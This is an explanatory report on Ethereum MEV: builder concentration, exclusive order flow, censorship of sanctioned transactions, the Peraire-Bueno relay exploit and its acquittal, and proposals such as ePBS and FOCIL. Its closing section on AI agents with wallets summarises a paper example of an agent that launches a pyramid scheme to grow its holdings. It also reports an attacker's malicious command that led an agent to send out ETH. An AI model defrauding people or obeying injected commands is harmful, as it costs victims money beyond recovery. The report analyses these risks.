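The two searchers and a third, Kayle, took about 73 percent of the $233.8 million the study estimated. By early 2025 their share was around 90 percent.

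Searchers who spread their trades among builders usually kept 30 to 70 percent of their revenue, while most of those tied to one builder kept 20 to 40 percent. Exclusivity probably cost searchers less than this gap suggests, because the figures leave out any money that builders refunded later. One searcher, Graves, sent all its trades to Titan and paid $353,100 on estimated revenue of $173,400. Either Titan was returning some of the money or the revenue estimate is too low.

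Kayle and Titan provide the most direct evidence of the loop between exclusive flow and market share. From June to September 2024, when more of Kayle's trading volume landed in Titan's blocks, Titan tended to have a larger market share the next day. When Titan's share was larger, more of Kayle's volume also tended to land in its blocks the next day. This pattern is consistent with the loop, but it doesn't prove that either caused the other, because both businesses were growing over those four months and two rising trends will usually correlate.

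Titan gained market share partly from rsync, whose share fell below 5 percent by September 2024. That month, Titan and beaverbuild together built 87.7 percent of blocks.

### Does the design itself cause concentration?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* that separating proposers from builders moved the pressure to concentrate from validators to builders. The separation was meant to keep validators decentralised by letting small ones sell their blocks for as much as large ones.

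They examined every Ethereum transaction from September 2023 to August 2025, grouping them by the contract that each one called. This gave them 164,249 order flows. To find the exclusive ones, they calculated a score for each flow in each week:

score = √R × Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / sᵢ)

Here R is the total that the flow paid to builders, pᵢ is the fraction that went to builder i, and sᵢ is that builder's share of all blocks. A flow that pays builders in proportion to their market shares scores zero. If 95 percent of a flow's payments go to a builder with half of the market, the sum is about 0.49 (treating all its rivals as a single builder). If that builder has only 5 percent of the market, the sum is about 2.65, because such a strong preference for a small builder is much less likely to be a coincidence.

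Zhang and colleagues added up the weekly scores and classified 75 flows as exclusive, 68 of them previously unreported. These flows provided 71 percent of builders' revenue from trading. The method probably overstates this share, because the factor √R helps large flows pass the threshold. Uniswap's public router narrowly passed it, and the researchers had to remove it by hand.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many small firms. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its HHI exceeds 0.18. The shares of the largest builders set the following limits on the index.

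| Period | Largest builders | Share of blocks | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | None dominant | At most 20% each | At most 0.20 |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | beaverbuild, rsync, Titan | 35%, 23% and 23% | At least 0.22 |
| September 2024 | beaverbuild, Titan | 87.7% together | At least 0.38 |
| 2025, before beaverbuild's move | beaverbuild, Titan | About 40% each | At least 0.32 |
| Mid-2026 | Titan | About 50% | At least 0.25 |

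The researchers divide the market's history into four eras. Until January 2023, builders benefited from ties to large groups of validators or from fast relay networks. Over the next nine months, they competed mainly on software. In the third era, exclusive flow became decisive and concentration rose sharply. In the fourth, from October 2024, the market was an oligopoly.

In this last era, the leaders' daily market shares no longer correlated with their income from exclusive flow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the leaders had become entrenched and no longer depended on steady exclusive income. But a correlation can also weaken because market shares have stopped changing much, and Titan's later results suggest that exclusive flow still matters a great deal.

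Exclusive flow is not enough by itself to make a builder large. The builder "I can haz block?" received more than 97 percent of the volume from an arbitrage contract that paid builders 5,715 ETH over the two years, yet it never reached 10 percent of the market. A builder with a single good source can win blocks when that source sends it valuable transactions, but has no advantage the rest of the time.

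Zhang and colleagues attribute the concentration to three features of the market: builders' costs don't rise as they grow, larger builders have better information than their rivals, and newcomers can't easily get the order flow they need. A builder that loses the auction by only 0.001 ETH also earns nothing from it.

This is a good explanation of why concentration persists, but it doesn't show that concentration was inevitable. The same design supported several competing builders for most of 2023. Exclusive deals, which the design allows but doesn't require, then became more common.

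### How beaverbuild gave up its own builder

In 2025 beaverbuild, then about the same size as Titan, announced it would close its own builder and move its business to BuilderNet. Flashbots, beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind had launched this shared network to make block building less concentrated.

BuilderNet's operators run their builders inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. Outsiders can check which program is running there. A searcher can therefore send a bundle to every operator without trusting each one not to copy it. The operators share their order flow, so a small operator can build blocks from the same transactions and bundles as a large one.

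At first, most of beaverbuild's order flow seems to have followed it to BuilderNet. Zhang and colleagues found that BuilderNet's mix of order flow in 2025 was nearly identical to beaverbuild's, and the network built 25.5 percent of blocks in January 2026. But Rosenmayr and Samadi traced whose blocks contained the most valuable suppliers' transactions and found that not all of those suppliers stayed.

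| Supplier | Earlier builder | Builder by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCP (arbitrage) | beaverbuild | BuilderNet only |
| Maestro (Telegram trading bot) | beaverbuild, then BuilderNet | Mainly Titan, from about February 2026 |
| jaredfromsubway (sandwiching) | beaverbuild | All large builders, roughly equally |
| Wintermute (arbitrage) | Its own builder, rsync | Titan, from about November 2025 |

In Rosenmayr and Samadi's data, Wintermute's flow came from rsync, which shut down in December 2025, although they count it as flow that BuilderNet failed to keep. Beaverbuild's clearest loss to Titan is Maestro. Jaredfromsubway's move also helped Titan because it ended an exclusive arrangement with Titan's main rival.

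They attribute the losses to BuilderNet's poorer service. Its operators had to use Flashbots' standard software, so they couldn't offer searchers custom features, and the sealed processors may have slowed them. A few milliseconds matter in arbitrage against centralised exchanges, where the winner is often the firm that can update its bid last. SCP, which stayed with BuilderNet, lost ground to Wintermute. By August 2026 beaverbuild appeared to have stopped running even its BuilderNet machines.

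BuilderNet also paid heavily for its market share. In September 2025, builders lost money on 70 to 82 percent of all blocks during a subsidy war that Quasar, a new builder, had started. Titan joined in, and the builder that Flashbots runs on BuilderNet later provided most of the subsidies. It often lost more than $100 on a subsidised block, while many other builders lost $1 to $8. Some of these losses may have been accidental, because a slow builder may fail to lower its bid in time when prices move against it.

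Zhang and colleagues argue that BuilderNet's special hardware makes entry harder and that operators who cooperate can keep more profit by not bidding against each other. The second concern is reasonable in theory, but the subsidies suggest that BuilderNet was giving money away to win blocks.

### How strong is Titan?

In August 2026, Rosenmayr and Samadi found that Titan was building about half of Ethereum's blocks and taking 80 to 85 percent of builder surplus, the part of a block's value that the builder keeps after paying the proposer. Greenfield has a stake in Gattaca, Titan's parent company, which is a reason to treat Rosenmayr and Samadi's interpretation more cautiously than the public data behind it. Titan's team commented on the article.

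The market is less concentrated than it was in September 2024 when measured by blocks, but much more concentrated when measured by surplus, because Titan's share alone would put the concentration index at 0.64 or higher.

Titan's surplus is now more than 80 percent of what it pays validators, up from 30 percent in mid-2025. At a ratio of 80 percent, a block that pays the validator 1 ETH leaves Titan 0.80 ETH, or 44 percent of the block's total value. Most other builders have a ratio of about 20 percent, which corresponds to 17 percent of the total.

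Titan has accumulated $211 million in surplus since the start of 2024, and beaverbuild $111 million. Titan's total apparently includes about $34 million from the disastrous AAVE purchase in March 2026. Both totals are upper limits on profit, because builders later refund an unknown amount to their suppliers.

Exclusive deals explain much of the gap between Titan's share of blocks and its share of surplus. A supplier with no preference would pay about half of its fees in Titan's blocks, but 12 of the 50 largest payers of priority fees paid more than 75 percent of theirs there. The authors believe that four of the seven largest deal only with Titan: Wintermute, the arbitrage searcher 0xbdb3, and the Telegram bots Maestro and Banana Gun. However, 0xbdb3 may not be entirely exclusive, because it also provided about 3 to 6 percent of the value of BuilderNet's blocks.

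A fifth large payer, a sandwich bot, appears to give all its profits to a builder called bobTheBuilder. The same team may run both, as SCP once ran both its searcher and beaverbuild. Titan, by contrast, gained its position largely through deals with outside firms.

It no longer needs to subsidise blocks, although it did so heavily when it was smaller.

### Entrenched power or deals that can end tomorrow?

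Zhang and colleagues describe the leading builders as entrenched. Rosenmayr and Samadi disagree, arguing that a builder has a separate deal with each supplier, must keep earning it through speed, reliability and special services, and cannot lock the supplier in.

The market's history supports them on one important point, that leading builders do lose their positions. Builder0x69 was among the largest in 2023 and then declined. Rsync had nearly a quarter of the market before Titan overtook it, even though Wintermute, one of the strongest arbitrage firms, owned it. More than a year later, Wintermute moved its own trades to Titan.

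But changes of leader have not opened the market. After each change, a few builders still built most of the blocks, and the recent moves mostly strengthened Titan. Rosenmayr and Samadi rely most on beaverbuild's decline, but that case is a poor test of whether a leader can lose its flow to a better rival, because beaverbuild had chosen to close the service its suppliers were using. A better test would be a large supplier leaving Titan while Titan was still performing well.

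Leaving a builder has also become harder for searchers. When Titan and beaverbuild each had 40 percent of blocks, a searcher could switch between them without waiting longer for its trades to be included. Today Titan has no rival of similar size to switch to. A searcher can instead send its trades to every builder, as jaredfromsubway does, but then it gives up the advantages of an exclusive deal.

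Refunds could help settle the question. Suppliers should be able to claim most of Titan's surplus if they can credibly threaten to leave, but Titan should be able to keep most of it if it is entrenched. Rosenmayr and Samadi say that refunds are common and growing, but builders often pay them later and in ways that are hard to trace on the blockchain.

Whichever reading is right, the contents of about half of Ethereum's blocks currently depend on one company, which could exclude transactions from them.

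### Would building the auction into Ethereum help?

Glamsterdam, the planned upgrade that would make relays less necessary, includes a change called enshrined proposer-builder separation. Monnot, d'Amato and colleagues specify it in *EIP-7732*, a formal proposal to change Ethereum. It would work as follows:

1. A builder registers with the protocol and deposits ETH.
2. It offers the proposer a payment, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of its block.
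3. The proposer publishes a block that contains the chosen offer but not yet the transactions.
4. The builder reveals the transactions.
5. A committee of validators votes on whether they arrived on time.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of the proposal, explains that the deposit allows the proposer to be paid even if the builder fails to reveal its transactions and the block stays empty. Proposers would therefore no longer need a relay to guarantee payment, and builders would no longer need one to hide their transactions until the proposer had committed. The change would also give the network about nine seconds instead of two to spread a block's contents, which would allow larger blocks.

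Builders and proposers may keep using relays for features that the protocol lacks, according to Ethereum's guide, *Glamsterdam*. The technical specifications listed in *ePBS, distilled* already cover how both relays and builders can send bids under the new system.

Glamsterdam is not yet running on Ethereum itself and has no activation date there. Developers activated it on the test network Sepolia on 6 October 2026. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) planned to activate it on a second test network, Hoodi, on 26 October, but postponed this four days beforehand because of a problem with how new gas prices affect existing contracts, not with the builder auction. A security review found roughly 200 issues, none critical, and Hoodi is now due to upgrade on 15 December, as Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*.

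EIP-7732 is unlikely to make block building less concentrated. It replaces an intermediary between builders and proposers, but exclusive deals are between builders and their suppliers, so searchers would have the same reasons as before to prefer a large builder. The deposit could even make it slightly harder for new builders to enter. Sigma Prime, which develops one of the programs that validators run, raised this among other objections in *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam*.

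Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value*, reached a similar conclusion from a simulation with 100 users, 50 builders and 50 proposers. Half of the builders looked for MEV and half only ordered transactions by fee. Across 1,000 blocks, the builder with the most valuable block won 97 percent of the auctions. The winning bid averaged 95 percent of that block's value, which was almost exactly what the second-best block was worth.

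In a simulation of a builder auction inside Ethereum's protocol, builders' profits were very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.84, where 0 means everyone earns the same and values near 1 mean one participant earns nearly everything. The paper's summary contrasts this with 0.17 for Ethereum without such an auction. The comparison is misleading because, according to the paper's results section, the lower figure describes proposers' revenue rather than builders' profits. The baseline is also a system in which validators build their own blocks, which Ethereum mostly abandoned in 2022. The simulation therefore suggests that an auction inside the protocol would still be concentrated, but not that it would be more concentrated than the present auction outside it.

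The model probably also understates how much value a dominant builder can keep. Its builders all draw on the same public transactions, though some receive them slightly later than others, and none has an exclusive supplier. As a result, proposers in the model receive about 95 percent of the value, compared with the roughly 56 percent that Titan's surplus ratio implies today.

Relay block merging, which Rosenmayr and Samadi describe as promising, would act on exclusive flow more directly. A relay would take transactions that only a losing builder had and add them to the winning block, as long as they didn't conflict with anything already there. Searchers could then work with a small builder without missing most blocks, which would weaken large builders' main advantage. However, merging would give relays a more active role just as Ethereum's developers are trying to make them unnecessary.

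## Who has tried to block or punish bots, and did it work?

Titan could keep a transaction out of about half of Ethereum's blocks. The best evidence of what such a refusal achieves comes from 2022, when the US imposed sanctions on the privacy service Tornado Cash. In 2024, a company on Solana cut off sandwich bots' view of pending trades, and US prosecutors charged two brothers with robbing sandwich bots on Ethereum.

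### Relays that refused sanctioned transactions

Tornado Cash hides the link between a sender and a recipient. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ETH, in a shared pool, and anyone who knows the secret key for a deposit can later withdraw it to any account. According to *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics post by New York Fed staff, North Korean hackers sent the service tokens from a theft of more than $600 million. On 8 August 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, banned Americans from dealing with it.

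Nobody could switch off the contracts, but companies that handled blocks could refuse to process transactions with them, and Flashbots and several other relays did. This mattered a great deal when Ethereum moved to proof of stake that September, because Flashbots' relay had nearly 81 percent of the market, according to Blockworks. By mid-October, more than half of Ethereum's blocks appeared to exclude sanctioned wallets, Haig reports in *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. The share peaked at 79 percent in November and fell to about 70 percent within a month, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend*.

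The filters also missed some sanctioned transactions. OFAC added new addresses on 8 November 2022, but Flashbots did not update its own list until two days later, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). *SoK*, a December 2022 survey of MEV countermeasures, found that Flashbots had been the only fully compliant relay before the November update, while three others that advertised compliance had let sanctioned transactions through.

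### How long the transactions waited

A sanctioned transaction only has to wait for a block whose producer doesn't filter. If a share p of blocks filters independently, the expected wait is

1 / (1 − p) blocks

Independence is a reasonable assumption here because the protocol picks proposers pseudo-randomly, so one filtering validator is no more likely than chance to follow another. With a block every 12 seconds, the formula gives these waits:

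| Share of blocks that filter | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.4 blocks, or 16 seconds | Practically zero |
| 50% | 2 blocks, or 24 seconds | Practically zero |
| 79% | 4.8 blocks, or 57 seconds | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 blocks, or 20 minutes | 78% |

*SoK* concluded that sanctioned transactions were delayed but not shut out, since some relays did not filter them. Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, call inclusion under these conditions a matter of "timing and luck".

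They also found that sanctioned addresses became busier at first. Transactions rose from an average of 11.7 in the five days before a listing to 25.9 in the five days after, perhaps because people were moving their money out. Over 50 days there was no significant difference. Boss and Bodó suggest that sanctioned users paid more to get into blocks, but the figures they give look like amounts of gas rather than prices, and a complicated transaction uses more gas whether or not its sender is bidding for priority.

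The same filter would harm a searcher much more, because most arbitrage opportunities disappear after one block, while somebody withdrawing savings can wait a minute. If 79 percent of blocks excluded a bot's transactions, the bot would lose roughly 79 percent of its opportunities. It could avoid this by moving to a new address, which Tornado Cash's contracts could not do.

### Why some validators kept including them

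Liberty Street Economics followed the ten largest proposers up to December 2023. Some proposed no blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions in a month, while others proposed more than 700. The two largest, which together proposed about 40 percent of blocks, kept including these transactions, and none of the ten changed its approach.

From August 2023, Titan built the blocks that carried nearly all of the Tornado Cash transactions included by those two proposers. The transactions could still get onto the chain, but much of that access now depended on Titan's policy.

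The researchers conclude that these proposers weren't acting for money, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15 to 23 percent less than others. This isn't convincing, because MEV-Boost normally takes the highest bid for a slot, and that bid can still be lower than what the average block pays. To test the motive, one would have to find proposers who turned down a higher bid for the same slot.

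Filtering would have been much more serious if validators had refused to vote for blocks containing sanctioned transactions. Haig quotes Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, warning that filtering validators could do this. With a large enough majority, they could make their own version of the chain the official one and keep those transactions out permanently. The formula above does not apply to this case because unfiltered blocks would be thrown away. The filtering described here took place only when builders and relays assembled and passed on blocks.

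### After the sanctions ended

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash contracts that nobody owned or controlled. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits, withdrawals and new users on three chains and found no rebound in use of the service after the delisting, though its data ended in June 2025, only three months later. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) studied the period before the delisting. According to its abstract, transaction volume and the variety of users fell for good, but net flows into most pools recovered to their earlier level or higher.

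The sanctions therefore reduced the use of Tornado Cash far more than the relays' filters can explain. By the formula above, the average wait was under a minute even when filtering peaked, which would deter almost nobody who wanted to hide a payment. The legal risk of dealing with the service probably deterred many.

Some relays still filter other addresses on OFAC's list. The share of compliant blocks had earlier fallen to 27 percent, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. On one day in late August 2026, MEV Watch, a tracker that campaigns against filtering, attributed 38.7 percent of relay deliveries to filtering relays. This isn't comparable with the earlier figures, because several relays can deliver the same block. There were 15,287 deliveries that day but 6,485 blocks, and one filtering relay delivered 3,641 of those blocks, or 56 percent.

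Most blocks contain no sanctioned transaction, so a builder can send them to every relay. If a block does contain one, the builder can send it only to relays that accept such transactions. The 56 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that 56 percent of blocks excluded a transaction. The chance of exclusion depends on which transactions the winning builder leaves out and whether the proposer takes blocks from any neutral relay, and MEV Watch measures neither.

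### Jito closes its mempool

Solana has no public mempool, because users send transactions directly to the validators due to produce the next blocks. Jito Labs, whose software most Solana validators run, had added a mempool-like system that held transactions for about 200 milliseconds, during which searchers could read them. Searchers used it for sandwich attacks as well as arbitrage, and Jito shut the system down on 8 March 2024.

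Within a day, this took away the bots' easiest view of pending trades. It also cost Jito money, because Jito earned a share of what searchers paid. But a validator still sees the transactions that users send it, and it can show them to a bot for a share of the profit. Private mempools that did this soon appeared.

The Solana infrastructure company Helius described the largest known case in January 2025. In 30 days, one program carried out about 1.55 million sandwich attacks and made a profit of 65,880 SOL, then worth about $13.4 million. Helius linked it to a private mempool run by a validator called DeezNode. The program averaged nearly 52,000 attacks a day, about 27 times the number that Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed against public transactions on Ethereum in late 2024. Transactions are much cheaper on Solana, so a bot there can profit from smaller trades.

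These figures don't show whether sandwiching as a whole rose or fell after March 2024. That would take separate counts from before and after the closure, made with the same method, and Heimbach and colleagues' total of 28 million sandwiches combines both periods. The closure did change who could take part. Previously, any searcher could read Jito's feed and bid against the others, but a private mempool admits only the bots its operator chooses, so those bots face less competition and can keep more of the profit.

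The Solana Foundation responded in June 2024 by expelling a group of validators from its delegation programme, which lends validators stake to help them earn rewards. According to press reports, the group numbered more than 30 and together had about 1.5 million SOL, well under 1 percent of all staked SOL. The Foundation could withdraw its own support but could not stop anyone from running a validator with other people's stake. Some stake pools, which spread customers' deposits among many validators, have since excluded validators they link to sandwiching.

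In 2025 Jito introduced a system that orders transactions inside sealed processors, similar to those BuilderNet uses on Ethereum. This addresses the cause more directly than closing the mempool did, because a validator using the system can't read a trade before fixing the trade's place in the order. It protects users only in blocks from validators that adopt it, and the validators that earn the most from a private mempool have the least reason to switch.

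### How the Peraire-Bueno brothers trapped the bots

The relay attack of April 2023 led to the first US criminal case over MEV. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two MIT-educated programmers, set out to take money from sandwich bots. Prosecutors valued the proceeds at about $25 million, while Flashbots had estimated $20 million.

Court reports from Chowdhary and from DL News' *Court dispatch* describe the scheme, which worked roughly like this:

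1. The brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited until Ethereum chose one to propose a block.
2. They sent eight bait transactions, which looked like purchases of tokens that few people traded.
3. Sandwich bots sent builders bundles that bought the same tokens first and sold them afterwards.
4. A builder put the bundles into a block and gave it to the Ultra Sound relay, which offered the proposer only the header.
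5. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check them and released the full contents.
6. The brothers built a different block, in which they sold the tokens to the bots instead of buying alongside them.

The false fields also made the relay's version of the block invalid, so the network could not accept it ahead of the brothers' version.

Suppose a pool that charges no fee holds 1,000 tokens and 100,000 USDC. The bait leads a bot to spend 900,000 USDC on 900 tokens, which leaves the pool with 100 tokens and 1 million USDC. The bot expects the bait order to push the price up further and then to sell at a profit. In the altered block, the attacker instead sells 900 tokens, worth 90,000 USDC at the starting price, for 900,000 USDC. The bot can then sell its own 900 tokens for only about 47,000 USDC.

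A bundle should run in full or not at all, but builders and relays enforce this rule, not the blockchain. Once the brothers could read the bots' signed transactions, they could use the purchases and discard the transaction order the bots had relied on. At trial, prosecutors showed a bot exchanging $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

Flashbots released a fix within 24 hours. The brothers later reported a different flaw in the system under the name "Low Carb Crusader", according to Toon (2026) in *Code is Law*.

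### A year of argument after a hung jury

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* announced charges in May 2024 of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Toon and DL News list a fourth charge, conspiracy to receive stolen property.

The trial, held in New York in autumn 2025, ended in a mistrial that November because the jurors couldn't agree. They told the judge that the case had distressed them and that some had broken down in tears, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Prosecutors wanted to retry the brothers, as Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO* records, while the defence asked the judge, Jessica Clarke, to acquit them.

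Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a false statement that could influence the person who receives it. The two sides disagreed over whether the brothers had made one. Prosecutors pointed to the bait transactions, which the brothers had designed to mislead particular bots. The bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow. James's lawyer replied that a bait transaction contained no promise that it would run in a particular position.

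Prosecutors also relied on the false header, and on the idea that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to behave honestly. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group, disputed the second theory in a brief to the court. It argued that nobody has to accept any terms before becoming an Ethereum validator, and that people can't be guilty of breaking an unwritten code that prosecutors described only afterwards. Coin Center, another advocacy group, made a similar objection.

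US courts have treated spoofing on regulated exchanges, in which a trader places orders while secretly intending to cancel them, as fraud. The DeFi Education Fund pointed out that traders on those exchanges agree to rules that require genuine orders, so by placing an order they promise that it is genuine. The brothers sent their bait orders to a network with no such rules.

Judge Clarke tested this argument at a hearing in 2026. The brothers had incurred slashing, a penalty in which Ethereum takes part of a validator's deposit for certain kinds of misbehaviour. Clarke asked whether slashing worked like a rule, and James's lawyer answered that it was only a disincentive. The prosecution thought the absence of terms did not matter because, according to MEV-Boost's specifications, the software should prevent validators from altering blocks.

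The brothers' use of bait is easier to defend than their use of the header. A sandwich bot reads strangers' orders to trade against them and has no agreement with those strangers. The relay, however, released the block's contents in response to a signature that was supposed to commit the validator to one block.

### Why the judge acquitted them

On 16 November 2026, Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers. She ruled that the trial evidence, even viewed in the light most favourable to the government, could not support a conviction because prosecutors had proved no material misrepresentation.

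The judge found that the false fields in the header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", as Chowdhary reports. The relay never checked them, so they could not have affected whether it released the block. The bait transactions contained no false statement, and the brothers had not placed them on a regulated market that banned such conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The scheme might have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost, but that did not make it fraud. The money laundering charge failed too, because it depended on there being proceeds of fraud.

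The reasoning about the header implies that relays may gain legal as well as technical protection by verifying more. If the relay had checked the two fields, it would have rejected the header and the attack would have failed. Because it didn't check them, the attack succeeded without the false data misleading anyone. Someone whose forged data passed a working check would be in a different legal position, because the relay would have relied on the forgery.

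The ruling doesn't make attacks on bots legal in general. Judge Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral or whether it broke laws they weren't charged under. She did not have to decide whether bot owners could sue for their losses, or whether sandwiching is unlawful. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's decision.

An appeal looks impossible in this case. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a hung jury, since success would mean a second trial. In the related case of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited a flaw in the lending system Mango Markets, a jury convicted him before the judge overturned the verdict, so an appeal court could restore it without a new trial. The government has asked for this, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal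 acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Since Judge Clarke compared the two cases, a decision on Eisenberg could weaken or strengthen her reasoning.

The prosecution did little to control the market. Flashbots closed the hole in a day, while the courts took more than two years after the indictment to reach a result. The case may have discouraged other attackers while a conviction seemed possible, though no data on relay attacks show this. The alleged victims were sandwich traders, a group few people would have chosen to protect.

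### Is MEV market abuse?

Financial regulators have been more critical of MEV than Judge Clarke's ruling might suggest. In 2022 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared it to front-running by brokers, which is illegal in conventional markets. But a broker owes a duty to the customer whose order it sees, while a searcher reading the mempool usually has no relationship with the sender. The comparison fits better when a private service or a builder misuses an order that a user entrusted to it.

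The European Union has gone furthest towards a rule on MEV. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) bans insider dealing and market manipulation in crypto-assets that trade on a European platform. Companies that professionally arrange or carry out trades must report suspicious activity, including in how a blockchain processes transactions. In March 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) cited MEV as a well-known example of what might indicate abuse.

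Read broadly, this could cover the arbitrage that keeps prices in line. A paper that ESMA published in July 2025 more carefully separated the benefits of arbitrage and liquidation from the harm that sandwiching does to users. That is close to the distinction Materwala and colleagues draw between creating value and diverting it. Enforcement would be difficult because, although anyone can find a sandwich on the blockchain, the operator may be anonymous and outside Europe, and it's unclear whether a builder or validator counts as a company that must report the sandwich.

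US regulators have mostly applied general laws to individual cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Eisenberg for manipulation in 2023, separately from the criminal case, but neither suit set a standard for ordinary searchers. Congress could set one. Judge Clarke's reasoning depended partly on the absence of market rules, and if a law required validators to keep a builder's block intact, a validator that signed a header and then altered the block would violate it.

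### Forcing transactions into blocks

Many Ethereum developers want to make exclusion harder, whoever attempts it. Their main proposal is EIP-7805, better known as FOCIL, short for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists. They hope to include it in Hegota, the upgrade planned to follow Glamsterdam. For each slot it would work as follows:

1. The protocol picks a committee of 16 validators at random.
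2. Each member publishes a short list of valid transactions that it has seen in the public mempool.
3. The builder has to include the listed transactions, unless the block is full or a transaction has become invalid.
4. Other validators compare the block with the lists they received in time, and refuse to vote for a block that wrongly left something out.

A single committee member can thus force a transaction into a block. If a share p of validators refuses to list a transaction, the chance that all 16 members refuse is p¹⁶, and the expected wait is 1 / (1 − p¹⁶) blocks. The table assumes that the same share of blocks would be filtered today, and that every committee member willing to list the transaction has room on its list.

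| Share that filters | Average wait today | Average wait with FOCIL |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 57 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 81 seconds |

FOCIL would fail in the case Köppelmann described, because it depends on most validators voting against blocks that break the rule.

FOCIL's backers worry about the few firms that now build most blocks. A government could pressure those firms far more easily than it could pressure thousands of validators. A builder could also exclude transactions for profit. In the earlier example, the borrower's loan becomes liquidatable when ETH falls to 1,807 dollars. If a builder held back the borrower's repayment until then, a bot could liquidate half the loan for a gain of 375 dollars and share it with the builder. With FOCIL, any committee member who had seen the repayment could force it into a block.

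Some critics object that FOCIL would expose validators to legal trouble, since a committee member in the US might have to decide whether to list a sanctioned transaction. Members can leave transactions off their own lists, which reduces this risk. But every voting validator would still have to reject blocks that omitted transactions other members had listed.

FOCIL would also remove a possible defense against theft. Today, if builders and relays agreed to refuse a thief's address, they could delay the thief for minutes or longer, perhaps long enough for keyholders to pause the contract under attack. With FOCIL, one committee member who didn't know or care about the theft could defeat the agreement. Ethereum's validators could still trap stolen money, as Sui's did in 2025, but only if most of them ignored the protocol's rules together.

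Anyone trying to restrain a searcher bot would lose less power under FOCIL. It guarantees a transaction a place in the block but not a position, so a builder could put the bot's transaction last, after a rival had taken the arbitrage. The bot would also have to reveal its trade in the public mempool to get onto an inclusion list. Builders could still refuse its private bundles and return what bots had paid them, as BuilderNet did after Aave's oracle error. FOCIL best protects transactions that only need to be included, such as a withdrawal from Tornado Cash, a borrower's repayment or a thief's transfer of stolen money.

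## How much does this market tell us about AI agents?

Searcher bots show that automated traders with many owners can compete for years without a common operator, and that a few firms can still come to control most of their access to the market. Both findings matter for AI agents, in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using other software. But few researchers have compared searcher bots with AI agents directly. Most compare AI agents with blockchains in general, or with high-frequency trading on stock exchanges.

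### What changes when an AI agent has a wallet?

Ari Juels, who co-wrote *Flash Boys 2.0*, has since written about AI agents. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that agents with cryptocurrency can do harm in ways that agents with bank accounts can't. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but a blockchain usually offers neither option.

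They describe three dangers. "Autonomy" means that nobody may be able to stop an agent's transactions or undo them. "Anonymity" means that nobody may be able to trace the harm to a particular agent, or even tell that an AI caused it. "Automaticity" refers to smart contracts that pay out as soon as someone meets their conditions, which could help an agent recruit accomplices who have no reason to trust it. In the paper's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. The scheme's smart contract could keep taking victims' money after somebody shut down the agent.

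The paper also lists real mishaps. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 but instead sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got a malicious command to another agent, AIxbt, which then sent the attacker about $100,000 in ETH. These cases show how expensive an irreversible payment can be, but they don't show that anyone tried to stop an agent and failed.

Marino and Juels accept that blockchains have more control points than their argument suggests, including exchanges and the issuers of dollar tokens. The bots' record supports a narrower version of their claim, that people can intervene but usually only after the first victims have lost money. Tether has frozen wallets, and the validators of Sui and Berachain have recovered or trapped stolen money. The paper's proposed defences, such as spending limits and human signatures for large payments, would act before the money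 moves.

An AI agent with a wallet can still be stopped. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", which modern agents already have to a large degree, from "execution autonomy", which blockchains offer. An agent generally lacks execution autonomy because somebody can switch off the server it runs on. The same is true of a single searcher bot, but not of the market as a whole.

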